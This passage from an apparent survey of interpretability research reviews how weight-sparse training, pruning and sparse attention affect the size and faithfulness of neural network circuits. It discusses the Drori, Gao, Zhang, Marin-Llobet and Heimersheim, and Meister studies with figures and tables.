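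Finally, Drori tried prompts slightly different from the ones used for pruning. Every "him" or "her" prompt in the pruning data had one male and one female name, so two rules fit the data equally well. A circuit could match the pronoun to the gender of the first name, or to the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules disagree only when both names have the same gender. For example, if the prompt has two male names, with Leo going to the shop and Alex urging him, the rule about the second name wrongly gives "her".

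Drori pruned the 3,072-channel model 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. The full model is right 89% of the time on mixed prompts and 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts, which means they relied on the second name. The drop from 89% to 81% means the second name could play some part in the full model, but a circuit that uses only that name leaves out the model's main method.

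All the runs used the same settings, so chance determined which rule a circuit followed. Drori could notice the problem because the two rules are easy to tell apart. With a more complicated behaviour, a researcher may not know which rules the prompts fail to distinguish.

### How normalisation makes up for missing nodes

Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady scale by dividing them by a measure of their size. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the residual stream, so the stream's values get smaller. The last normalisation step then divides by a smaller number, which gives the remaining contributions a larger effect.

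Suppose that 50 nodes each write 0.1 in favour of the right answer, for a total of 5, and that normalisation divides the stream by 10. The output step then receives 0.5. If pruning keeps only five of those nodes, they write a total of 0.5. If the stream has also shrunk so much that normalisation divides it by 1, the output step still receives 0.5. The five nodes then appear to produce the whole effect, although they contribute only a tenth of it in the full model.

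To prevent this rescaling, Drori recorded the divisors in the full model and used them in the pruned one. Circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, so rescaling had made them look smaller than they were.

However, freezing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. Circuits from the 3,072-channel model did better on same-gender prompts than before, but circuits from the 1,024-channel model did worse, which surprised Drori. The worse result may have been bad luck. All 100 runs for each model and task used the same pruning settings, chosen by an automated search, so one poor choice could have affected every run for that model. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle.

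Gao and colleagues' models also rescale their residual stream, so they have the same loophole. Holding removed nodes at their average values probably narrows it, because the stream keeps its average content and should shrink less. But the researchers also readjust the scale of the pruned model's output scores before measuring the loss, and this too can turn a small difference between scores into a confident prediction.

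### A fault in the pruning method

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the tests provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The circuits in the four tests all came from pruning that set removed nodes to zero. Drori now thinks that setting them to their average values might have produced more faithful circuits, though these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

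Circuit research on dense models has similar problems. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their full models. Two of the three circuits failed to behave like the full model on these inputs.

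Drori's criticism applies less to some of the original findings, because Gao and colleagues checked them outside the pruned circuit. They predicted from the bracket circuit that the full model would fail on long lists, and it did. They also found that the channel encoding the type of quotation mark still did so across ordinary training text. Both results would be unlikely if the circuits were merely artifacts of pruning.

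Sheng and Fu report another result of this kind from their models of logical proofs, some of which need one rule and others several. The circuits for multi-rule proofs include parts that the circuits for the individual rules lack. When Sheng and Fu ablated only those parts in a sparse model, accuracy on multi-rule proofs fell, while accuracy on single-rule proofs largely held up. The rest of the model was intact, so this effect cannot come from a few surviving nodes taking on new roles.

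Drori suggests repairing the pruning method and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. This requires a good measure of faithfulness, which has been hard to find. Drori ranked nodes by how much removing each one raised the task loss, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit examined scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on almost every input, and Drori suspects that they only keep the activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. Leaving them out may therefore do little harm to an explanation.

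### Random and adversarial ablation

One commenter on Drori's post, a researcher who splits models' weights into components, had seen similar failures and blamed them on removing everything outside the circuit at once. For example, if one node outside the circuit raises the right answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant. But removing either one alone shifts the score by 3, so the full model depends on both. In a large model, a search can find sets of important nodes whose effects cancel out when removed together, in a way that scores well on the task.

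The commenter proposes varying which nodes are removed. The researcher still decides which nodes belong to the circuit, but any combination of the others may be removed. The combination is chosen either at random or by an adversary, which is a second search for the combination with the highest loss. A circuit can then no longer depend on one convenient set of nodes being removed, and the commenter thinks freezing the normalisation also becomes unnecessary. An adversary that could pick a new combination for every input could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so the commenter's group makes it use one combination for a whole batch of inputs.

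Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this idea to a dense model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use, and trained a separate network to predict which pieces matter for each token. An average of 205 pieces matter per token. Training favours splits that preserve the model's output when the other pieces are removed, in both random and adversarial combinations. The forum post announcing the paper adds that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding the pieces that mattered, and that this casts some doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks.

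Bushnaq and colleagues' own split fails against a strong adversary. They let the adversary improve its choice step by step and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the original model, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting every weight matrix in the model to zero gives about 67. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, so it remains unclear how strong an adversary a circuit should withstand.

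### When a single weight matters

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids most of these difficulties because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove only one weight at a time. The rest of the model remains intact, so a few surviving nodes cannot replace it. They also examine when a weight matters across text similar to the model's training data, rather than on a single task.

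The researchers set a nonzero weight in an MLP layer to zero, run the model on a large sample of text and record how much the predictions change at each token. They take the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens of context on each side, and give them to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions of the weight. Each description is a short Python function that predicts whether the weight should matter at any given token. For example, a function might check whether the token is a digit.

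To score a description f, the researchers compare four losses. L₀ is the loss of the intact model, and L∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. For L_f, they put the weight back only at the tokens where the description holds, and for L_¬f only at the tokens where it does not. Then:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_¬f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

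Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. Restoring the weight only where the description holds lowers the loss to 2.001, so the recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010, or 0.9. Restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.008, so the inverse is 1 − 0.008/0.010, or 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery (0.9) and one minus the inverse (0.8). The description passes because its score of 0.8 is above the study's threshold of 0.75.

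Recovery and inverse can add up to something other than 1, as they do here, because attention carries a change at one token to later ones. If a weight affected only the prediction at its own token, each would be the share of the effect on its own set of tokens, and the two would always add up to 1. In most of the study's examples the sum is close to 1, so the inverse adds little information beyond the recovery.

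A description that holds for every token would pass on both numbers, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, but it would be uninformative. The study therefore rejects any description that holds for more than half of all tokens. With this limit, a random description should also not score much above 0.5. For example, one that picked 40% of tokens at random would recover about 40% of the effect and score about 0.4.

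### How many weights have a description

The best of 100 candidate descriptions may have scored well partly by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested each winning description on new text, first on one sample and then on ten others. A weight counts as robust only if its average score on those ten exceeds the threshold and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get.

They examined four models. One is a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, with about 99% of its weights set to zero. Two are Drori's, one dense and one with about 98% of its weights set to zero. The last is Pythia-70m, a dense language model with about 70 million parameters, trained on a broad mixture of text. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

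| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Robust over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models' lead over the dense models grows as the test gets stricter. Between the two story models, it rises from less than twofold on one new sample to more than sixfold on ten. When the text changed, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with only 47% in Pythia-70m. Many of the dense models' apparent successes were therefore due to chance features of the text used.

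The abstract gives "12 to 31%" for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. An earlier abstract, under the firmer title *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, and these figures match the column for one new sample. The robust rates, 15.0% and 9.6%, are the ones to use. They count only nonzero weights in MLP layers.

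These rates depend on which language model writes the descriptions. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test with other language models, the share of weights that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points and was higher with stronger language models. The four models being tested stayed in the same order, so the evidence that sparse models do better is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

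The two story models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text, but they are not perfectly matched. The study describes them as having the same architecture, yet the only dense model listed in Drori's post is 128 channels wide, while the narrowest sparse one is 1,024 channels wide.

The sparse and dense models also differ in how much individual weights matter. The sparse models have many weights whose removal raises the loss by at least 0.0001 per token, and about a quarter of these have a robust description. The dense story model has hardly any such weights, and the sample from Pythia-70m contained none. A weight in a dense model may therefore lack a robust description because its effect is too small to measure, rather than because its role is hard to describe. According to the study, sparse models also do better among weights of similar importance, but this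 comparison can't be made with Pythia-70m for the most important weights.

### What the descriptions leave out

About 85% of the nonzero weights in the Python model and 90% in the sparse story model have no robust description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the weights that are zero when they write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation.

A weight without a description may still be interpretable. The Python functions work well for tests such as "is this token a digit?", but they cannot test whether a phrase refers to a person, and they work poorly for anything that depends on distant text. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When the functions could check only the current token, the best description of this weight scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes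 a string. When they could also check the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. A more expressive language for descriptions would presumably make it possible to describe other weights too.

In the sparse story model, one neuron is most active on verbs of speech and has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects; the effects of the other 66 were too small to measure. Of the 20, six matter on verbs such as "said" and "whispered", three on verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven around commas and full stops. These descriptions are far more detailed than the label "speech verbs", but not all 20 pass the test. The description of a weight that matters on "would" and "could" recovers only 27% of the weight's effect.

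Small effects can also be misleading. If two weights do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant. Researchers who remove one weight at a time cannot detect this redundancy, just as those who remove everything at once cannot detect two nodes that cancel each other.

Because the score is based on average loss, it can also miss some of what a weight does. For one weight in the story model, the description "the token is 'as'" has a recovery of 1.22, which means the model does better when the weight is present only at those tokens than when it is present everywhere. Unless this is noise, the weight does some harm at other tokens, yet the description still passes the test even though it doesn't mention this harm.

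The new samples come from the same kind of text as the old ones, so the study does not show whether the descriptions would hold on unfamiliar inputs. Drori's circuits failed on prompts that differed from the pruning data only in the gender of one name.

A description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The study lists this as a limitation, although its abstract makes the broader claim that a description "identifies what the weight is used for". For example, one weight in the Python model connects residual channel 690 to neuron 1203 in a late MLP layer, and it matters when the current token is `import` or `from`. That description is nearly perfect, with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. To explain what the weight computes, a researcher would still have to find out what channel 690 represents, how the neuron combines it with its other inputs, and how the neuron's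 output changes the prediction.

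## Removing weights from a model already trained

Pruning sets most of the weights of a trained dense model to zero, which takes much less compute than training a sparse model. ("Pruning" can also mean searching for a circuit, which leaves the model unchanged.) If pruned models had the small circuits that Gao and colleagues found in models trained to be sparse, anyone with a dense model could make it easier to interpret with very little compute.

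### Choosing the weights to remove

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero from a model already trained to use all its weights. Weight-sparse training applies the same criterion while the model is still learning.

A small weight can still matter if its input is usually large. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method called Wanda that takes this into account. It runs the model on a small sample of data and gives each weight the score

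|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j across the sample. A weight of 0.2 on an input of size 10 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.2 first, and Wanda would remove the 0.5. Wanda also ranks the weights separately for each output, so every output loses the same share of its connections.

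The choice of pruning method matters a great deal for language models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The intact model scored 17.7. With half its weights removed, it scored 53.1 under Wanda and 2,583 under magnitude pruning.

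Even careful pruning damages a model, because removing a weight changes the values that later layers receive. Researchers therefore usually fine-tune the pruned model, training it briefly with the removed weights held at zero so that the remaining weights can compensate. This makes it harder to study how pruning affects interpretability. Fine-tuning changes even an unpruned model, so a difference between the original and the fine-tuned pruned model could come from either step.

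### Concept detectors in a pruned image network

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) was an early test of how pruning affects interpretability. It studied ResNet-50, an image classifier that is not a transformer. Frankle and Bau thought pruning might help by removing weights that obscure a simpler function, hurt by squeezing many concepts into less space, or make no difference.

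They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. At each stage they used network dissection to count how many of 2,048 units detected a labelled concept. For a unit to count as a detector, the overlap between the image regions where it was most active and the regions with that label only had to exceed 5% of the area they covered together.

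After eight rounds of pruning, 16.8% of the weights were left. The network was as accurate as before, and the number of concept detectors had barely changed. Further pruning reduced both. The same happened in three networks with different random starting points. Even with 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept.

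Pruning did not affect interpretability, as measured by network dissection, until it also reduced accuracy. But network dissection examines units one at a time, so this experiment would not show whether the circuits connecting them became smaller or larger while the units kept their meanings.

### Comparing circuits fairly

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, directly examined the circuits in DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang pruned the model to 70% and 90% sparsity, then fine-tuned it for two passes through the training images. Zhang trained some versions on the correct labels and others to imitate the original model's outputs (distillation).

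The most important control is a dense model that received the same fine-tuning on labels without any pruning, because it shows how much of a change comes from fine-tuning alone. Zhang measured how well the neurons most important to a class separate images of that class from other images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.853. Fine-tuning alone lowered the score to 0.773, while the model pruned to 70% scored 0.791, so pruning recovered a little of the selectivity lost to fine-tuning.

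Zhang adapted Gao and colleagues' search method to find class circuits. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that reproduces the full model's decision about whether an image belongs to one class, such as "American alligator", when every other node is held at its average activation. The model has 74,160 nodes, and Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes from each version of it.

The circuits must reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes. When Zhang trained circuits on the correct labels instead, the search could find rules that the model does not use. In one test, Zhang trained circuits to output the target class for images of an unrelated class. Circuits in the dense model learned this false rule with 92.9% accuracy on new images. Drori's search similarly found circuits for nonsense continuations in language models.

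Zhang also limited the way normalisation can make up for missing nodes. Let s be the divisor that a normalisation step would use in the partly ablated model, and s₀ the divisor in the full model on the same image. Zhang's clamp makes the step divide by whichever is larger:

max(s₀, s)

Drori had instead fixed the divisor at s₀. When Zhang tried that, average values sometimes made the activations much larger than usual, and dividing them by s₀ produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. Nine of the 60 circuits in that test ended up with no nodes.

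Finally, comparing circuit sizes requires equally faithful circuits, since a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to be less accurate. Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's κ, the agreement between the circuit's decisions and the model's, corrected for chance. The correction matters because a heavily pruned model rarely recognises the class, so a circuit that always outputs "no" would often agree with it. For each class, Zhang found the least faithful circuit among the models and trimmed the others until their κ fell to the same level. For the alligator class, the lowest κ was 0.68. The dense model's circuit had reached 0.72 with 16.7% of the nodes, and trimming it to match reduced that share to 15.8%.

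### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

Pruning simplified the weights in one respect. Zhang treated each MLP block as a graph, with units as points and weights as links, and used a clustering algorithm to divide it into 12 groups with as little connection between them as possible. Because sparse graphs are easier to divide, Zhang also divided equally sparse copies made by shuffling the weights into random positions. The modularity gap is how much more connected the groups are in the shuffled copies than in the real model.

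| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Circuit's share of surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| Dense, fine-tuned | 81.6% | 0.27 | 0.24 points above dense (separate comparison) | not compared |
| Wanda 70%, fine-tuned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| Wanda 90%, fine-tuned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%, while fine-tuning alone left it unchanged. Most of the increase at 70% comes from which weights were removed, and little from the values of the rest. When Zhang shuffled the surviving weights only among the surviving positions, the gap was 0.33.

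Pruning did not make the circuits smaller. Measured as a share of nodes, the circuits of the four Wanda-pruned models, including the distilled ones, were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than the dense model's. In a separate comparison of three models, fine-tuning alone added 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% sparsity added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning to 70% made the circuits 2.12 points larger than the dense model's. Pruning also did not make the circuits of different classes more separate. The share of a circuit made up of nodes common to nearly all classes changed little at 70% sparsity and rose by about 11% at 90%.

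An increase of 0.84 points on a base of 15% is small, and part of it may come from the test itself. Ablation damages pruned models more, so they may need larger circuits for that reason alone. When Zhang held a random 10% of the nodes at their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models at 70% sparsity kept about half, and those at 90% kept almost none. In a check on 20 classes, Zhang replaced the removed nodes' activations with those from other images. The distilled model at 70% sparsity still had larger circuits, but the one at 90% showed no clear difference.

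The result also depends on the clamp. Without it, the pruned models' circuits looked slightly smaller than the dense model's, but the difference was within the margin of error. No setting that Zhang tried clearly shrank the circuits. The evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. A second vision transformer, DeiT-B, gave similar results on 20 classes.

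### Counting weights instead of nodes

The same circuits look 3 to 9 times smaller if one counts their weights, because the pruned models have fewer weights overall. The dense model's circuits contain 22.8% of its weights. At 70% sparsity, the circuits contain 24.2% of the surviving weights, which is about 7.3% of the original number, or roughly a third of the dense model's figure. At 90% sparsity, they contain 24.9% of the surviving weights, which is about 2.5% of the original number, or roughly a ninth of the dense model's figure.

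Pruning removed weights throughout the model, so the circuits lost connections too. Any other group of nodes would show a similar reduction. Having fewer connections helps somewhat if a researcher wants to trace them by hand, but each circuit still contains millions of weights even at 90% sparsity. The number of nodes to interpret has not fallen, and the model's decision depends on at least as large a share of the model as before.

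### Restoring the missing weights

Drori's results showed that circuits found by such a search may not be the ones the full model uses, in which case their size would mean little. Zhang therefore tested the dense model's circuits another way, by pruning the model to 70% sparsity without fine-tuning and then restoring only the removed weights that connect nodes within one class's circuit. If the circuit contains what the model needs to recognise the class, restoring these weights should repair much of the damage.

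Pruning cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in that class's circuit brought it back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the fall in the log probability of the right class after Wanda pruning, and 81% after magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes reversed at most 42%. In each case, the restored weights made up only about 4% of those in the model's main layers.

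In a stricter control, Zhang restored weights from outside the circuit that matched the circuit's weights in layer and pruning score, and so should have been about as important in general. Restoring them reversed only 8% of the damage from Wanda, which suggests that the circuits identify connections that matter to a particular class. About two-thirds of the model's weights are still missing in this test, but all its nodes are in place, so the result cannot come from a few surviving nodes compensating for ablated ones. Zhang tested only the dense model's circuits this way, not those of the pruned and fine-tuned models.

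### Sharper maps from light pruning

Several studies of image models report that light pruning makes the models' decisions easier to explain. Most use saliency maps, which mark the pixels that seem to have influenced a decision. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) looked for "sweet spots", levels of pruning that improve both accuracy and the quality of the maps. They found one at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and one at 25.8% in ResNet-50. Among the transformers, Swin had a partial one at 50%, and ViT-B/32 had none.

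A map's score depended on how much of it fell within the outline of the object in the picture. This rewards maps that point where a person would look. If a model recognises fish by the hands of the angler holding them, an accurate map would get a low score.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, came closer to testing faithfulness by removing the pixels that a map ranked highest and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, maps from one common method did best on this test at about 20% pruning, while maps from another did best at 50–70%. The maps also became more concentrated on a few pixels. But the concepts that the researchers extracted from the network's recognition of parachutes became less coherent from 30% pruning onwards. At 70%, most of these concepts mixed parachutes with unrelated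 textures or had nothing to do with them, although accuracy had barely changed.

Neither study describes a dense control with the same amount of retraining, so the gains may come from the retraining rather than the pruning. Zhang's results also give a reason to distrust tests that remove pixels. When Zhang deleted the pixels that a map ranked highest, the pruned models' confidence fell quickly, which is normally a sign of a good map. But it fell almost as quickly when the pixels were deleted in random order. The map's advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.01 at 90% sparsity, so most of the apparent improvement in the explanations came from the pruned models being more fragile.

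### Pruning for a single image

Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, use pruning differently, as a step in explaining one decision. They take the image in question and make altered copies of it, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. For each layer with weights W, inputs X and outputs Y on these copies, they look for a sparse matrix V that minimises

‖VX − Y‖²

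Pruning the network for a single image produces a thinned copy that behaves like the original on that image but may be useless on others. An ordinary interpretability method is then applied to the copy. A neuron that responds to both car parts and cat paws can be confusing in the full network. If the image shows a cat, the connections for car parts contribute little, so pruning is likely to remove them.

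To test this, the researchers trained networks to misclassify images that contained a small patch, such as a heart emoji. Since the patch caused the mistake, an accurate saliency map should mark the patch. Across ten ways of making such maps, SPADE reduced the average error from 8.99% to 3.45%. With SPADE, people were right 69.8% of the time about which part of an image had influenced the network, compared with 56.7% without it.

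This is better evidence than a sharper-looking map because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They chose how much to prune each layer by maximising performance on such measures, but report that the same settings worked with other patches and on ordinary images. SPADE makes individual decisions easier to explain but leaves the network itself as dense as before. Each image needs its own pruned copy, which takes about three seconds to make in the fastest version.

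### What pruning does to language models

Researchers studying pruned language models have mostly tested whether existing explanations still hold. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, started from a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and that John then gave someone a drink, the circuit supplies the right name, Mary. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the MLP neurons but no heads, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The heads that copy the answer still worked, but they attended mainly to John.

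A researcher who checked only that the circuit's heads were present would have concluded that the old explanation still held. However, the experiment provides little evidence about pruned models in practical use, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka did no fine-tuning and the model's perplexity on simple stories rose from 11.5 to 74.6. They also describe the method as removing the neurons with the smallest weights but attribute the result to losing those with the largest.

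Borobia and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the intact Gemma 3 1B, another small language model, still reconstructed the model's activations well after Wanda had removed half the weights. The share of variation that the SAE missed rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. But the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, so it hardly worked as a language model any more. Evidently, an SAE can still fit well even when the model no longer computes anything useful with the features.

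One study's main finding is that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that rarely fire survive pruning better than common ones. At 30% magnitude pruning in Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a close match in an SAE trained on the pruned model, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. But fewer than 4% of features matched between two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points, so SAE features depend heavily on where training starts. The comparisons before and after pruning appear to use the same starting point. Rare features get few updates during training, so they might match simply because training didn't move them far from that starting point in either SAE.

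### Rewriting the weights as sparse factors

Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence that a dense language model can yield smaller circuits after training. Their method replaces each weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. In their main experiments, they replaced only one MLP matrix and compared circuits only when the replacements' losses differed by at most 0.001. On all four tasks in GPT-2 Small, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from transcoders or from a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method. This held even when they set removed units to zero instead of to their average values.

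Yan and colleagues also tested whether splitting the matrix into new units was enough by itself. They made two exact factorisations of the same matrix with dense factors, one using a standard mathematical method and the other using random directions. Both needed more edges than the sparse version to preserve the same behaviour. This is partly because the matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a unit with dense factors uses up to 3,840 edges, however narrow its role in the task. They report that their circuits also used fewer units than the trained replacements did, which is harder to explain by the density of the factors.

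This does not contradict Zhang's result. Zhang compared circuits made of a model's own nodes before and after pruning, while Yan and colleagues compared several ways of replacing those nodes with new ones. They did not show that their circuits are smaller than circuits made of the original neurons. Zhang suggests that the results differ because of the new units, since pruning keeps the old ones and any mixture of roles they already had.

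### Why sparse training might work where pruning does not

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. The 16-fold advantage of weight-sparse models is in edge counts, which fall in any sparse model. Drori counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse-trained models on both pronoun tasks. However, Drori's main comparison let normalisation compensate for missing nodes, and Zhang's pruned circuits also looked smaller without the clamp. It is still unknown how much of the advantage would remain in a node count that used the clamp.

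The degree of sparsity differs even more. Zhang's sparsest models keep one weight in ten, while those of Gao and colleagues keep as few as one in 1,000. The pruned models' circuits showed no sign of shrinking between 70% and 90% sparsity, though a benefit could still appear at much higher levels. Light sparsity may not be enough even with sparse training. Yan and colleagues used a sparse-trained model for comparison, with about 68% of its weights at zero, and its circuits failed the ablation test on two of four tasks. Pruning can't easily go beyond 90%, because at that level it had already lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by about 20 points. Gao and colleagues could also widen their models as they made them sparser, while pruning doesn't add neurons.

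The language and vision results are hard to compare because the tasks are so different. Closing a string requires one simple rule, and a sparse model did it with 12 nodes. Recognising an alligator probably depends on many visual cues, and Zhang's dense circuits average about 11,000 nodes. The two studies define nodes differently, but that can't explain such a large difference. A fairer comparison would be to prune and fine-tune a language model, fine-tune a dense copy in the same way, and look for circuits in both on simple tasks.

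Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a model's computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation already organised around dense ones. Wanda and magnitude pruning remove weights without regard to their function, so they do nothing to keep a class's computation in one place. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), by contrast, describes further training meant to concentrate one chosen behaviour in a circuit small enough to test exhaustively. The method keeps a cut only if that behaviour and the model's general performance on new text both hold up. Otherwise, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

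An older result by Frankle and Bau complicates the hypothesis. They reset their pruned networks to near the start of training and retrained them with sparse connections, but the number of concept detectors did not rise. However, they had used a dense network to choose those connections, and they measured units rather than circuits. As a more direct test, Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start and comparing its circuits with those of the pruned models.

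## Making attention sparse

A model can keep all its weights and still use fewer links between tokens. In each attention head of a language model, these links form an attention pattern, a table of how much weight each token gives to itself and to each earlier token. Each token's attention weights normally add up to 1.

### Attention as an explanation

Attention patterns are easy to read as explanations because they give each word a numerical weight. If a model classifies a film review as negative and gives 60% of its attention to "dreadful", that word looks like the reason. Researchers can see this without training a second model or running an ablation.

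Most patterns are less tidy. The standard function for turning scores into weights, softmax, gives token i the weight

exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ measures how well the token's key matches the query. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some weight. An alternative called sparsemax chooses the weights closest to the scores themselves, provided that none is negative and they add up to 1. This often sets the lowest-scoring tokens to exactly zero. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

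Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the appeal of sparse patterns with two small transformers that add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary one spreads its attention over all the tokens, in patterns that look like noise. The other, which they trained with a penalty on links, first attends to the digits it has to add and then, in the next layer, to the carried digit if there is one.

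Many words can influence a head that attends to only a few positions, because the head reads each position's residual stream, which after the first layer also holds information from other tokens. If every token attends to only two others in each layer, its stream can depend on three tokens after one layer, nine after two, and 81 after four.

### Which words mattered

Researchers already disagreed about whether ordinary attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that those other measures are not the ground truth either.

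Treviso and Martins (2020) found that, by their own measure, sparse attention was more useful for explaining a model's decisions. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested how sparsity affects the match between attention and the words that mattered to the model's decision. They used three classification tasks, two that labelled reviews as positive or negative (IMDb and SST) and one that sorted newsgroup posts by topic (20News). For each task they trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and a two-layer transformer with one attention head. Both models turn each word into an internal representation, and attention then determines how much each representation counts.

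They first checked how closely each representation corresponds to the word at its position. They measured how widely the influence on it was spread over the input, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). With softmax, the transformers averaged 0.76 on IMDb, 0.48 on 20News and 0.73 on SST. In a 100-word review, a score of 0.76 is equivalent to 33 words sharing the influence equally. With sparsemax, the averages were slightly lower, at 0.72, 0.46 and 0.63. So even if attention picks out a single position, many words may have influenced the representation there.

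Models can also move information between positions. Meister and colleagues forced a trained transformer to use attention weights very different from its original ones, without retraining it, and its accuracy on IMDb fell from 89% to 71%. A new transformer trained to have attention weights that differed from the original's by a similar amount reached 87%. It had presumably learned to store the information needed for the task at the positions it would attend to.

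They then compared attention with influence on the output, which they estimated from how much a slight change in a word's starting values would change the output. They made the same comparison for the internal representations. The table shows how well the two rankings agree, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Model and task | Input words, softmax | Input words, sparsemax | Internal representations, softmax | Internal representations, sparsemax |
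|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

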